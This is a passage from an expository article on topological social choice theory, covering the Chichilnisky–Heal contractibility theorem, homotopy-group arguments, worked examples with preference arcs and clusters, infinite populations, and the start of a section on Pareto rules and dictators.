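The Möbius strip is the band we get by giving a strip of paper a half twist and gluing its ends together. Its points correspond to unordered pairs of directions on the circle. Pairs of equal directions form the strip's single edge and pairs of opposite directions form its centre line, so widening the gap between two agents from 0 to 180 degrees, as in the proof for the midpoint rule, moves us from the edge to the centre line. A Chichilnisky rule would have to move the whole strip continuously onto its edge while leaving every point of the edge in place. But following the edge once takes us twice round the strip,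 so any continuous map from the strip to a circle makes an even number of turns along the edge. Leaving the edge in place requires exactly one turn, so no such rule exists. *The Moebius strip and a social choice paradox* (Candeal and Induráin, 1994) proves that the two-agent theorem is equivalent to a topological property of the strip.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem allows discontinuous rules, and some of them are discontinuous only in rare cases. One example is the midpoint rule with a tie-break that, when the two agents are exactly opposed, selects the midpoint with an angle of at least 0 and less than 180 degrees. This rule is anonymous, meets the Pareto condition, and is continuous except where the agents are exactly opposed. If the agents' directions are independent and equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, they come within two degrees of exact opposition about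 once in 90 profiles. In a town with two factions that want opposite things, this could happen all the time. Whether the discontinuity matters in practice therefore depends on the preferences that people actually have.

Rules that treat agents differently are also possible, as dictatorship and Lauwers's weighted rule show, but the sum formula still constrains them. If a rule is continuous and unanimous, the agents' degrees are integers that add up to 1, so at least one agent has a nonzero degree. That agent can bring about any social preference by reporting a suitable preference, whatever the others report.

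Finally, the theorem assumes that every direction is admissible. Chèze notes that the proof fails if even one point is missing from the sphere. On the circle, if no agent can have the preference at 0 degrees, every angle is strictly between 0 and 360, and the average of the agents' angles is continuous, anonymous and unanimous. A Chichilnisky rule is possible here because the remaining space is contractible. However, averaging still violates the Pareto condition when the agents' preferences are just either side of the gap, as it does on the full circle.

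## The exact condition under which a rule exists

Suppose the preference space P is path-connected, so that a continuous path joins any two preferences, and is a parafinite CW complex, which roughly means that we can assemble it from simple pieces. Chichilnisky and Heal (1983) proved in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox* that P then has a Chichilnisky rule for every finite number of agents n ≥ 2 if and only if P is contractible.

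Lauwers observes that the proof uses only the shape of P. The theorem would still hold if the points were locations or colours instead of preferences.

### Spaces made of cells

We build a CW complex in stages, starting with separate points. We then attach line segments by gluing their ends to the points, discs by gluing their edges to what is already there, solid balls by gluing their surfaces in the same way, and so on. Each piece is called a cell. Gluing both ends of a segment to one point makes a circle, and gluing the whole edge of a disc to one point makes a sphere. A complex is finite if it has finitely many cells. It is parafinite if it has finitely many cells in each dimension, even if it has cells in infinitely many dimensions.

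Smooth manifolds and polyhedra are CW complexes. Lauwers reports that Heal and Baryshnikov think the class covers most preference spaces that arise naturally in economics, while Horvath points to some shortcomings. Outside the class, a space can have a rule without being contractible. The set of rational numbers, for example, can't shrink continuously to a point, because a path from one rational number to another would have to pass through irrational ones. But the average of rational numbers is rational, so averaging is a Chichilnisky rule. Averaging fails for the set of irrational numbers, because the average of two irrational numbers can be rational, but taking the minimum works.

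### Homotopy groups

Homotopy groups extend the idea of degree from spheres to other spaces.

The first homotopy group of P consists of the loops in P that start and end at a fixed point x₀. Two loops count as the same if one deforms continuously into the other within P while its ends stay at x₀. We combine two loops by following one and then the other. A loop followed by its own reverse deforms into the constant loop, which never leaves x₀, so every loop has an inverse. For the circle, this group is the integers under addition, since only the net number of turns matters.

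The second homotopy group uses maps from an ordinary sphere into P instead of loops, and the higher groups use higher-dimensional spheres. When P is itself an ordinary sphere, every loop can be shrunk to a point, so the first group is trivial, meaning it contains only the constant loop. The second group is the integers, and each map corresponds to its degree.

If a space is contractible, all its homotopy groups are trivial, because every loop or sphere in it shrinks to a point along with the space. J. H. C. Whitehead proved in 1949 that the converse holds for path-connected CW complexes. It fails for some other spaces, such as a "double comb" with infinitely many teeth that Lauwers describes, which has trivial homotopy groups but isn't contractible.

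### Why a rule requires a contractible space

The proof starts from the idea behind the equation 1 = nd for spheres. Let F be a Chichilnisky rule for n agents on P, and let g be a loop in P. If all the agents follow g together, society follows g too, by unanimity. If one agent follows g while the others stay at x₀, society follows some loop h, and by anonymity h is the same whichever agent moves. The agents' joint movement deforms into one in which they move one after another, as it did in the square of profiles. Therefore

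g = h + h + … + h = nh.

The same argument works for spheres of every dimension. So each element of each homotopy group is n times some other element.

Writing the combination as a sum assumes that the order of the loops doesn't matter. On a figure of eight it does, since going round the left ring and then the right is different from going round them in the opposite order. *On the homotopy type of choice spaces* (Samaga, 2018) gives a short argument that order can't matter on any space with a rule. If agent 1 follows one loop and then agent 2 follows another, we can deform the movement so that agent 2 goes first, because the two agents move independently. By anonymity, society responds to agent 2 just as it would to agent 1, so society's responses to any two loops can be taken in either order. Every loop is one of these responses repeated n times, so any two loops can also be taken in either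 order.

Now suppose that some homotopy group of P is not trivial, and take the first such group. By a theorem of Hurewicz, this group is isomorphic to a homology group, which we can calculate from the cells of P. Since P has only finitely many cells in each dimension, every element of the group is a sum of multiples of elements from a finite list. A commutative group with this property is the direct sum of finitely many copies of the integers and a finite group.

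The group contains no copies of the whole numbers, because 1 is not n times a whole number. The group is therefore finite. If it has m elements, then m times any element is zero. But P also has a rule for m agents, so every element is m times some element, and hence zero. The group is therefore trivial, which contradicts our assumption. So all the homotopy groups of P are trivial, and by Whitehead's theorem P is contractible.

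### Why a contractible space has a rule

In a convex space, averaging is a rule for any number of agents. In a contractible space that isn't convex, the average of some preferences may lie outside P, and we need a way to map it back into P.

Place P in a Euclidean space, which may need infinitely many dimensions, and let K be the convex hull of P, the smallest convex set that contains it. Because P is contractible, there is a continuous map r from K to P that leaves every point of P where it is. The rule is then

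F(p₁, …, pₙ) = r((p₁ + … + pₙ)/n).

The rule is continuous because averaging and r are both continuous. It is anonymous because the order of the agents doesn't affect the average. It is unanimous because if all agents have the preference p, the average is p, and r maps p to itself.

We can construct r by extending it from P to the rest of K one cell at a time, starting with the lowest dimensions. When we reach a cell, r already sends its border into P. Since P has no holes, the image of the border can shrink to a point within P, and the stages of the shrinking determine where r sends each point inside the cell. This construction fails when P is the full circle. The convex hull is then the disc, and r would have to map the disc continuously onto its edge while keeping every point of the edge fixed, which Brouwer's theorem rules out.

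In the example of the town with parks and roads, if no agent wants more parks and fewer roads, the admissible directions run from 0 to 270 degrees. Let R be the point on the circle at 315 degrees, in the middle of the gap. A straight line from R through the average of the agents' preferences meets the circle again at an admissible direction, which becomes society's preference. If one agent is at 0 degrees and the other at 90, their average is the point (0.5, 0.5), and society's preference is at about 64 degrees. For any two exactly opposed agents, the average is the centre of the circle and society's preference is at 135 degrees.

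Averaging the agents' angles would also be a rule here and would give 45 degrees in the first case. Lauwers draws two projections for the quarter circle, one of which leans towards one end of the arc. Anonymity allows this because it requires the rule to treat the agents alike, but not the goods.

Projecting from R, like averaging angles, violates the Pareto condition when the agents are at the edges of the gap, 0 and 270 degrees.

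### A rule for one number of agents

A committee that always has two members needs a rule only for n = 2. But the proof that P must be contractible also used rules for other numbers of agents. With a rule for only two agents, the proof still excludes copies of the integers, but not every finite group.

Consider a clock with three hours, 0, 1 and 2, on which 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. Every hour on this clock is twice another, since 1 = 2 + 2 and 2 = 1 + 1. The formula

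F(x, y) = 2(x + y)

treats x and y alike, and it is unanimous because 4x = x on this clock. There is no similar formula for three agents, because x + x + x is always 0.

Some infinite-dimensional complexes have this clock as their first homotopy group and have trivial other homotopy groups. One of them has a single cell in each dimension, so it is parafinite. It has a Chichilnisky rule for two agents but not for three. A parafinite complex can therefore have a rule for one value of n without being contractible.

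*On the Topological Social Choice Problem* (Weinberger, 2002) proved that a connected finite complex is contractible if it has a rule for at least one number of agents n ≥ 2. A rule for two agents therefore implies a rule for every other number of agents.

One way to prove this is to fix everyone except agents 1 and 2 at some preference e. The rule then combines two preferences into a third, so it acts as a kind of multiplication on P. By a 1961 theorem of William Browder, a connected finite complex with such a multiplication is either contractible or has a homotopy group that contains a copy of the whole numbers. The second case is impossible, since 1 is not divisible by n.

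The published version, *On the topological social choice model* (Weinberger, 2004), also characterises the infinite complexes that have rules. Some of these complexes are not contractible. Samaga describes the case where a rule exists for every n. The space is then, up to deformation, a product of spaces that each have at most one nontrivial homotopy group, and we can divide the elements of that group by any positive whole number, as we can with fractions.

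We can build a space like this from an endless row of circles, each joined to the next by a tube. The first tube winds twice round the second circle, the next winds three times round the third, and so on. One turn round the first circle then deforms into two turns round the second, or six round the third. One turn round the second circle therefore counts as half a turn round the first, and loops further along the row give a third, a quarter or any other fraction of a turn. The space has infinitely many cells of the same dimension, so it doesn't contradict Chichilnisky and Heal's theorem, and it seems unlikely to arise in economics.

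Samaga also studies continuous majority functions, which return a preference whenever more than half of the agents have it. This condition is stronger than unanimity, and it makes anonymity unnecessary. Suppose there are three or more agents, and one agent's preference follows a loop g while the others stay at x₀. The majority stays at x₀, so the social preference does too. If all the agents' preferences follow g, the social preference must also follow g. But its path is also the sum of its responses to the individual agents, which are all constant, so every loop is trivial. The same holds for spheres, so the space is contractible. Conversely, Samaga shows that every contractible, locally finite complex has a majority function.

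### Earlier work on means

Eckmann's 1954 article on means went beyond spheres, the case Aumann had treated. Lauwers credits Eckmann with proving, for the special case of polyhedra, the theorem that Chichilnisky and Heal later found.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the version with a single n. Weinberger presents it as an extension of Chichilnisky and Heal's work. Macías-Virgós, Pereira-Sáez and Simón-García state it for finite complexes in *Higher Social Choice* (2025) and attribute it to Eckmann and, independently, to Chichilnisky. Eckmann returned to the subject fifty years after his first article, in *Social choice and topology: A case of pure and applied mathematics* (2004).

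### Spaces in several pieces

So far P has been path-connected. If P has several components, a rule exists exactly when each component is contractible. Fang states this for finite complexes, where the existence of a rule for just one number of agents again implies that each component is contractible.

To see why every component must be contractible, suppose all the agents' preferences lie in one component C. We can move them continuously within C until they all agree, and society's preference is then the shared one, which is in C. Because the rule is continuous, society's preference stays in one component throughout, so it was also in C before the move. The rule for P therefore gives a rule for C, so C must be contractible.

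In the other direction, the agents can choose a component by majority or plurality, with a fixed order to settle ties. The agents whose preferences lie in the winning component then use a rule for that component. Nobody can move gradually from one component to another, so this doesn't violate continuity. Majority voting on whether to have more or less of a single good is the simplest case, since each component is a single point.

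### A test for spaces defined by equations

Deciding whether a given space is contractible can be hard. Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites raise this objection in *Solving the social choice problem under equality constraints* and give a test that uses only calculus. Their axioms are the same, but each agent names a favourite option, so the points of the space are options rather than preferences.

The options are the solutions of m equations in more than m unknowns,

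g₁(x) = c₁, …, gₘ(x) = cₘ,

where the functions are smooth and the set of solutions X is bounded. Suppose that at every solution the gradients of the functions are linearly independent, which means that no gradient is a combination of the others. Then there is no Chichilnisky rule. The reason is that X is a closed manifold, a space like a circle or a sphere that has no edge, and no component of such a space is contractible. Since the gradients are independent for almost all values of the constants c₁, …, cₘ, a typical problem of this kind has no rule.

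A rule is possible only if the constants take special values. Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites consider the set Y defined by all but one of the equations. They prove that if Y is bounded and connected, the gradients of the functions defining it are independent on Y, and a further technical condition holds, then a rule can exist only if the constant in the remaining equation is the largest or smallest value that its function takes on Y.

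An example from the 2016 version of *Solving the social choice problem under equality constraints* has the two equations

x⁴ + 2(y² + 1)z² + y² = 1 and 2x² − 2y² = 1.

The first equation describes a deformed sphere, on which 2x² − 2y² takes values from −2 to 2. The constant 1 is neither the largest nor the smallest of these values, so there is no rule. The result for separate components gives the same answer, because the solutions form two closed loops, one where x is positive and one where x is negative, and neither is contractible.

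If we change the constant from 1 to 2, only the points (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) are left, and a rule exists. Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites show that for almost all functions, setting the constant to the function's largest or smallest value guarantees a rule. They apply this to a case where several people have to choose a firm's inputs and the owner demands a certain level of utility. The people choosing can have a rule if the owner demands the highest attainable level, but not if the owner settles for an intermediate one.

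The example suggests a less surprising explanation. A typical smooth function on a bounded set like Y reaches its maximum only at isolated points, often just one, so an owner who insists on the maximum leaves the others almost nothing to decide.

### Dividing up the profiles

If no continuous rule works for all profiles, a group can divide the profiles into pieces and use a different continuous rule on each. Macías-Virgós and colleagues study how many pieces the group needs, following earlier work by Carrasquel, Lupton and Oprea. They require that each local rule be anonymous and unanimous, and that the agents be able to move gradually from their own preferences to society's.

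For two agents on the circle, three pieces are enough. The first covers all pairs that are not exactly opposed, and there society uses the midpoint rule. The second covers every opposed pair except 90 and 270 degrees, and there society takes the midpoint that lies between 0 and 180 degrees. The third is the pair 90 and 270 degrees, for which society takes 0 degrees.

In general, Macías-Virgós and colleagues prove that the smallest number of pieces lies between two known measures of a space's complexity. The lower one, topological complexity, comes from robotics. For two agents, it is the number of separate sets of continuous instructions needed to steer a robot from any position in the space to any other. The upper one is the number needed if the return journey must always follow the same route in reverse.

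### Infinite populations

The limit rule for an infinite sequence of agents is undefined if their preferences don't converge. In their paper on infinite populations, Chichilnisky and Heal solve this problem with an ultrafilter, a mathematical device that selects one of the preferences to which the sequence keeps returning. If the agents' preferences alternate between p and q, it selects either p or q.

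The resulting rule is continuous under a suitable definition of closeness, satisfies the Pareto condition, and has no dictator, even on the full sphere. But it is not anonymous, because in the alternating profile, if each odd-numbered agent swaps preferences with the next agent, the result changes from p to q or from q to p.

The rule also distributes power strangely, because no finite group of agents has any influence on the result. If the agents have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, all those after the twentieth together have less than a millionth of the total weight, yet they alone determine the result. Chichilnisky and Heal show that the rule is a limit of dictatorships and describe the ultrafilter as an "asymptotic dictator".

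If we require full anonymity, whether a rule exists depends on how we define closeness between infinite profiles. In the product topology, two profiles are close if they nearly agree for a long enough initial run of agents. *Topological Aggregation of Preferences* reports that Efimov and Koshevoy, and also Lauwers, proved that no rule exists under this definition.

Suppose infinitely many agents have the preference p and infinitely many have a different preference q. By anonymity, we can rearrange them so that the first thousand have q, or the first million, without changing the result. As this initial run gets longer, the profile approaches one in which everyone has q, so by continuity and unanimity the result must be q. But if we put the agents with p first, the same reasoning shows that the result must be p, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of P, so even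 a convex space has no rule.

A uniform definition of closeness, which compares all agents at once, does allow rules on some spaces. If the space is a parafinite complex, it must still be contractible, because a fully anonymous rule for infinitely many agents gives a rule for any finite number n of agents. We get the finite rule by repeating the n agents' preferences endlessly to form an infinite profile and applying the infinite rule to it.

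*Topological Aggregation of Preferences* also considers a continuum of agents, one for each point of the interval from 0 to 1. Each agent has negligible weight, and the size of a group is the length of the part of the interval it occupies. Anonymity here means that if the population divides into groups of equal size, each with a single shared preference, the groups can swap preferences without changing the result. When the preference space is a parafinite complex, such a rule exists if and only if the space is contractible.

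The proof follows the finite case. A rule for the continuum gives a rule for n agents if we replace each agent with an interval of length 1/n. Conversely, if the space is contractible, we can average the whole population's preferences with an integral to get a point in the convex hull, then map that point back into the space.

The paper adds that every continuum rule deforms continuously into an average of this kind. We learn little about the rule from this, because any two continuous maps into a contractible space deform into each other. With finitely many agents, even a dictatorship on such a space deforms into an average.

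## Which sets of preferences qualify, and what happens when different groups are pooled

Chichilnisky and Heal's theorem reduces the question of whether an aggregation rule exists to whether the preference space is contractible. Several restrictions that economists already use make the space contractible, although some of the aggregation rules on these spaces have undesirable properties.

### Wanting more of every good

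Suppose everyone in the town wants more parks, more roads, or both, and no one wants less of either. Their linear preferences then lie on the arc from 0 to 90 degrees, which is contractible. If three agents are at 10, 20 and 80 degrees, the mean of their angles is about 37 degrees and the median is 20.

The difference matters if the town considers giving up three units of parks for five units of roads. An agent at angle θ accepts if 5 sin θ > 3 cos θ, which means that θ is above about 31 degrees. Two of the three agents refuse. The median goes with them, but the mean does not. Other rules give other answers:

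| Rule | Society's angle | Does society accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest angle | 10° | no |
| Mean of how many units of roads each agent thinks one unit of parks is worth | 19.2° | no |
| Median angle | 20° | no |
| Sum of the arrows, scaled to length one | 35.6° | yes |
| Mean angle | 36.7° | yes |
| Mean of how many units of parks each agent thinks one unit of roads is worth | 64.2° | yes |
| Highest angle | 80° | yes |

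All seven are Chichilnisky rules on this arc. (An agent at 0 or 90 degrees makes one of the two exchange rates infinite, and the social preference is then at that end of the arc.) *Solving the social choice problem under equality constraints* mentions the mean, maximum and minimum as rules on any interval, and adds that most auction methods satisfy the axioms. The axioms don't determine which rule the town should use. Under the lowest-angle rule, one agent who cares only about parks prevails over a thousand who care only about roads.

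The two exchange-rate rules use the same information, but their results are 45 degrees apart because one measures value in roads and the other in parks. Lauwers reports a result from data analysis about rules for numbers that avoid this problem by not depending on how the scale is stretched, as long as the order is kept. If such a rule is also continuous and anonymous, and always gives a result between the lowest and highest number, it must sort the numbers and pick the one in a fixed position, such as the lowest or the second lowest. With an odd number of agents, the median is one such rule.

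Nonlinear preferences that favor more of every good also form a contractible space. In her paper on manifolds of preferences, Chichilnisky gives an explicit rule for aggregating them. For each option, we find the bundle with equal amounts of the two goods that each agent likes exactly as much as that option. Society then ranks options by the average of these bundles.

Suppose one agent has utility xy and another has x + y. The first likes (1, 4) as much as (2, 2), and the second likes it as much as (2.5, 2.5), so its score is the average of 2 and 2.5, which is 2.25. The first likes (3, 1.5) about as much as (2.12, 2.12), and the second likes it as much as (2.25, 2.25), so its score is about 2.19. The first agent prefers (3, 1.5) and the second prefers (1, 4), and society chooses (1, 4) because its score is higher.

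This rule also meets the Pareto condition, because an option that everyone prefers gets a higher number from every agent. It violates independence, since the comparison depends on how the agents rank both options against points on the diagonal.

Chichilnisky states the result for any set of smooth preferences that all increase along one common curve. The extension to agents who don't all want more of every good needs care, because their averaged slopes can cancel at an option away from the curve. The social preference is then not one of the smooth preferences in the set.

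### Preferences with a peak

Duncan Black introduced the best-known restriction on preferences, single-peakedness, in 1948. Chichilnisky's survey defines preferences as single-peaked if we can arrange the options in a line so that each agent has one favourite, the peak, and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Preferences over a tax rate are single-peaked if everyone has an ideal rate and dislikes moving further above or below it.

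Condorcet's profile abc, bca, cab is not single-peaked however the options are arranged on a line, because each option is last for one of the agents, and under single-peaked preferences the middle option is never last. When preferences are single-peaked and the number of agents is odd, the median peak beats every other option in a majority vote. Against an option to its right, for example, it gets the votes of every agent whose peak is at the median or to its left.

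With two goods, the options can't be arranged along a single line. Suppose each agent has an ideal combination of parks and roads and ranks options by how close they are to it. Let the agents' ideals be (1, 1), (3, 1.5) and (1.5, 3.5), and let the options be a = (1, 1), b = (3, 1) and c = (2, 3). The agents rank the options abc, bca and cab, so majority voting produces Condorcet's cycle.

A Chichilnisky rule still exists. We can identify each preference with its ideal point, and the ideal points form a convex set, so we can take the average of the agents' ideal points as society's ideal point. Here the average is about (1.83, 2), which gives the social ranking cab. This rule also satisfies the Pareto condition. If every agent's ideal point is closer to a than to b, all the ideal points are on a's side of the line halfway between the two options, and so is their average.

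In *Social choice and the closed convergence topology* (1991), Chichilnisky proved that much larger spaces are contractible. One consists of the strictly quasi-concave preferences, for which a mixture of two different options is always strictly better than the worse of the two. Such a preference can't have two best options in the square, because a mixture of them would be better still. The smooth preferences among these also form a contractible space. So do the smooth preferences whose gradient is zero at exactly one option inside the region, their maximum. Chichilnisky attributes contractibility in all three cases to the unique peak.

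These spaces have no hole, even though they contain preferences very close to the linear ones in every direction. For example, an agent whose ideal point is a thousand units east of the square ranks the options in it almost exactly as an agent with a linear preference at 0 degrees does. If we move the ideal point round a large circle, we get a loop of preferences that nearly matches the circle of linear preferences. But we can shrink this loop to a single preference by gradually moving all the ideal points to the centre of the square.

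For the same reason, agents who want nearly opposite things can compromise. If their ideal points are equally far to the east and west of the centre, the average is the centre. With exactly linear preferences, there is no ideal point to move, so the impossibility remains. The shrinking also requires a definition of closeness under which an ideal point can move into the square without a jump. The basic model's distance between unit arrows doesn't allow this, because the arrows have no direction at the ideal point.

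### Leaving out one preference

The smallest restriction on linear preferences is to exclude a single direction. For three goods, this leaves a sphere with one point missing. We can project the remaining points onto a plane by drawing lines from the missing point through each of them. We then average the agents' positions in the plane and map the average back to the sphere.

Points near the missing one land very far out in the plane, so agents who hold those preferences have a very large influence. The same happens with two goods. If we exclude 0 degrees and flatten the rest of the circle onto a line in the same way, then when one agent is at 1 degree and another is at 180, society is at 2 degrees.

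Averaging the angles gives 90.5 degrees instead, but that rule is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the town excludes all directions within half a degree of 0, the rule is continuous, because no agent can move gradually across the gap. But mistaking an agent at 359 degrees for one at 1 degree still changes the average of two agents as drastically as it did on the full circle.

### When society rejects what everyone wants

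On the arc from 0 to 200 degrees, averaging the angles is a Chichilnisky rule. If one agent is at 0 and the other at 200, society is at 100 degrees. Now consider the change (0.1, −1), which adds a tenth of a unit of parks and removes one unit of roads. To see who favours it, we multiply each part of the change by the matching part of the agent's arrow and add:

- The agent at 0 degrees has the arrow (1, 0) and gets 0.1.
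- The agent at 200 degrees has the arrow (−0.94, −0.34) and gets about 0.25.
- Society, at 100 degrees, has the arrow (−0.17, 0.98) and gets about −1.

Both agents favour the change but society rejects it, so the rule violates the Pareto condition. This happens because the average lies on the longer path between 200 degrees and 0. The shorter path runs through 280, which is outside the arc.

Some rules on the arc do meet the Pareto condition. One takes the median angle, or the lower of the two middle angles if the number of agents is even. The result is always some agent's own preference, so it favours any change that all the agents want. With two agents, this rule favours lower angles. It also requires the preferences to lie along a line, and with three or more goods they generally have no such order.

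### Does contractibility mean agreement?

Chichilnisky and Heal describe contractibility as a generalisation of earlier conditions under which majority voting works, including single-peakedness and limited agreement. Limited agreement requires that any three options include a pair that no two agents rank in opposite orders. Lauwers reports that Heal interprets contractibility as a kind of limited agreement. For example, if the set of preferences is a sphere with one point missing, everyone agrees not to move in the missing direction.

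Contractibility is a much weaker condition than agreement about options. The arc from 0 to 200 degrees is contractible, but for any two options, some preference in the arc favours the first and another favours the second. This is because the preferences that favour one option over another all lie in one half of the circle, and an arc of more than 180 degrees can't fit in one half.

Nor does contractibility make majority voting consistent. A short derivation shows this for agents at 0, 100 and 200 degrees, who vote on three changes to the town's budget:

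| Change | Agent at 0° | Agent at 100° | Agent at 200° |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) to (3, 3) | for | for | against |
| (3, 3) to (1.8, 3) | against | for | for |
| (1.8, 3) to (2, 2) | for | against | for |

All three changes pass by two votes to one, which returns the town to where it started. The median rule avoids this cycle by placing society at 100 degrees, but it has to overrule the majority on the third change to do so.

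Chichilnisky states in her survey that a space is contractible exactly when some continuous deformation of it is single-peaked. However, a deformation can change the preferences completely. Since a contractible space can be shrunk to a single preference, it may become single-peaked only after all disagreement has disappeared. She also calls contractibility "topological" unanimity, but this too describes how the preferences can be deformed, not what the agents think.

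Lauwers makes a similar objection using a spiral. A spiral is contractible because it is a bent piece of line, which we can straighten without tearing. But it is hard to say what people would agree about if their preferences lay along one. He finds Heal's interpretation difficult to extend to contractible spaces in general.

### Limited arbitrage in markets

In her paper on intersecting families of sets, Chichilnisky calls conditions of this kind a limit on social diversity, a phrase she takes from Heal. She has also argued that the same limit determines whether markets work. *A Unified Perspective on Resource Allocation* (Chichilnisky 1999) starts with traders who each own some goods and have preferences over bundles of them. Some trades would keep increasing a trader's utility no matter how many times the trader repeated them. The trader's market cone is the set of prices at which all such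 trades cost something.

Limited arbitrage means the market cones share at least one price. At that price, nobody can gain without limit at no cost. Chichilnisky claims that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a competitive equilibrium to exist, and also for a Chichilnisky rule to exist.

Suppose there are two goods, one trader has utility x + y and the other x + 2y, and each can promise to deliver goods they don't have. If the first trader gives the second two units of y in exchange for three units of x, each gains one unit of utility. They can repeat this trade forever, so there is no equilibrium. The first trader's market cone contains only prices in the ratio 1 to 1, and the second's contains only prices in the ratio 1 to 2. The cones have no price in common, so limited arbitrage fails.

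Yet these traders' preferences are at 45 and about 63 degrees, on an arc for which we have seen seven rules. The equivalence therefore can't hold for every preference space that contains them. It depends on how we build the space from the traders' market cones. In her 1991 paper on markets, Chichilnisky stated the equivalence for "a well defined social choice problem".

A theorem about convex sets connects the two conditions. It states that a family of convex sets has a point in common if and only if the union of every subfamily is contractible. The theorem applies to groups of agents with linear preferences over two goods when each group's preferences fill an arc of less than 180 degrees, because the rays from the origin through such an arc, excluding the origin itself, form a convex set.

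Suppose three groups have preferences in the arcs from 0 to 150, from 120 to 270 and from 240 to 390 degrees, where 390 is the same direction as 30. Each group has a rule. Any two groups together also have one, because their arcs overlap to form a single arc of 270 degrees. But the three together cover the whole circle, so they have none, and checking only pairs of groups would not reveal this. Chichilnisky shows that in a market with N goods it is enough to check every set of N + 1 traders, so with two goods it is enough to check every set of three.

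### Pooling two groups

When the arcs are wider than 180 degrees, pooling just two groups can cause the problem. Suppose one group's preferences run from 0 to 200 degrees and the other's run from 180 through 360 to 20. Each arc is contractible, so each group has a rule. Together the arcs cover the circle, so by the impossibility theorem the combined group has no rule.

These groups do have preferences in common, from 0 to 20 degrees and from 180 to 200. The sets of rays through their arcs are not convex, so the theorem about convex sets doesn't apply. Because the overlap is in two pieces, a path can leave the first group's arc through one piece and return through the other, making a loop round the circle.

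Suppose the second group's arc stopped at 340 degrees instead. The groups would share only the preferences from 180 to 200, and their union, from 0 to 340, would have a rule. Extending the second arc from 340 to 380 gives the groups more preferences in common, but it also closes the gap in the circle. So the amount of overlap between two groups' preferences doesn't determine whether they have a joint rule.

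### Separate clusters

Now suppose the admissible preferences form two separate arcs, cluster A from 30 to 60 degrees and cluster B from 210 to 240. Each arc is contractible, so a rule exists, but any such rule must include a vote between the clusters.

As long as each agent's preference stays within its cluster, continuity prevents society's preference from moving to the other cluster. Which cluster society's preference is in can therefore depend only on which agents are in A and, by anonymity, only on how many are.

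With five agents, unanimity requires A to win if all five are in A, and B to win if none are. The axioms allow either outcome when one to four agents are in A, so there are 16 possible voting rules. Majority voting is one. Another lets A win whenever the number of agents in A is odd, so A wins with one supporter but loses with two.

Society can't choose a compromise such as 135 degrees, because that preference is not admissible. The losing agents can at most influence where society's preference falls within the winning cluster. If the vote is close, one agent can turn society's preference in nearly the opposite direction by changing sides.

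The existence condition doesn't limit how far apart the components can be. If the town admitted all the preferences from 30 to 240 degrees, the space would be a single arc and averaging would allow compromises, which could help even if no agent ever held one of the added preferences.

### Agents with different preference spaces

If agents have different sets of admissible preferences, as employers and union members might, the usual anonymity axiom has no meaning for some profiles.

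One way to restate the axiom is to require anonymity only within each group, which is easy to satisfy. Society could average the employers' preferences and ignore the union's, if the employers' space is convex or an arc. This rule still satisfies unanimity.

A stricter version requires the result to stay the same under every swap that both agents can make. Return to the two 200-degree arcs, and let agent 1's angle θ₁ be between 0 and 200 and agent 2's angle θ₂ between 180 and 380. A short derivation gives a rule:

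F(θ₁, θ₂) = (θ₁ + θ₂)/2 − c(θ₂),

where c is 0 if θ₂ is at most 200, 180 if θ₂ is at least 360, and rises steadily in between. The correction is necessary because agent 2's angle for a shared preference may be a full turn larger than agent 1's. If both agents are at 10 degrees, for example, then θ₂ is 370, the plain average is 190, and the correction brings it back to 10. If agent 1 is at 190 and agent 2 at 10, society is at 100, and it is still at 100 if they swap.

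The rule is continuous, respects unanimity whenever the agents share a preference, and satisfies this form of anonymity. Such a rule can therefore exist for two agents if each one's preferences are restricted to a separate space, even though none exists if both can have any preference on the circle. But the rule is unattractive because it violates the Pareto condition. For example, when agent 1 is at 190 degrees and agent 2 is at 280, it places society at 145.

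### Finding where the conflict is

The existence theorem determines whether a space has a rule, but it doesn't identify which agents' preferences are hard to combine. *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (Sargsyan, 2026) addresses a related question for finite rankings. Several sources, such as search engines or reviewers, each rank only the options they have seen. The aim is to find one ranking that agrees with all of them.

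Sargsyan draws a graph with a point for each source and a line between sources that share an option. Each source's ranking also ranks the options it shares with each connected source. This arrangement is a sheaf, which attaches data to the parts of a space and specifies how the data must match where the parts meet. The obstruction locus is the set of lines whose two sources rank their shared options differently.

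Suppose three sources give the rankings ABC, BCD and CDA, each listed from best to worst. The first two agree about B and C, and the last two agree about C and D. The first and third disagree about A and C, so the obstruction locus contains only that pair.

A second test detects conflicts that don't show up in any pair of sources. Suppose one source ranks A above B, another ranks B above C, and a third ranks C above A. Each pair of sources shares only one option, so no two disagree and the obstruction locus is empty, but no single ranking agrees with all three.

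To detect this, Sargsyan merges the sources into one and draws an arrow from each option to every option that some source ranks below it. A common ranking exists if and only if the arrows contain no cycle. The order of merging doesn't matter. Merging can cause the first test to miss a conflict. If we merge two of the three agents in Condorcet's profile, the number of conflicting pairs drops from three to zero, but only because the merged agent has no consistent ranking to compare.

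The second test took about a millisecond for 12 options and five sources. Sargsyan estimates that trying every possible ranking would take nearly three minutes.

These tests are less informative for voters who may reasonably disagree. In a simulation with 50 voters and eight options, 174 of the 179 pairs that Sargsyan compared were in conflict. The method treats any disagreement about shared options as an error to locate and repair, whereas an aggregation rule is supposed to resolve disagreements. The results also depend on which pairs the modeller compares. And because the tests examine one profile at a time, they can't show whether a preference space has a hole. They could still help a committee find which members' rankings conflict before it chooses a rule.

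## Giving up anonymity: Pareto rules, dictators and manipulators

A group that doesn't want to exclude any linear preferences can keep continuity if its rule treats the agents differently. Dictatorship is one such rule, but under others everyone has some influence. Chichilnisky (1982), in *The topological equivalence of the pareto condition and the existence of a dictator*, showed that these rules resemble dictatorship in a precise sense if they also meet the Pareto condition. Her critics accept the mathematics but doubt that the resemblance matters.

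### Why one agent has a special position

Suppose F is a continuous rule for n agents and two goods that meets the Pareto condition. Suppose also that every agent except agent k has a preference at 0 degrees, while agent k's preference makes one full turn anticlockwise from there. The agents have at most two different preferences, so the Pareto condition keeps society's preference on the shorter arc between the two. Until agent k's preference reaches 180 degrees, society's is between 0 degrees and agent k's. After that, it is between agent k's and 360 degrees.

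When agent k is exactly at 180, the Pareto condition does not restrict society's choice, but continuity requires that choice to lie on both halves of the circle, which share only the points 0 and 180.

- If society is at 180, it sides with agent k. It has gone halfway round and completes the turn along with agent k, so agent k's degree is 1.
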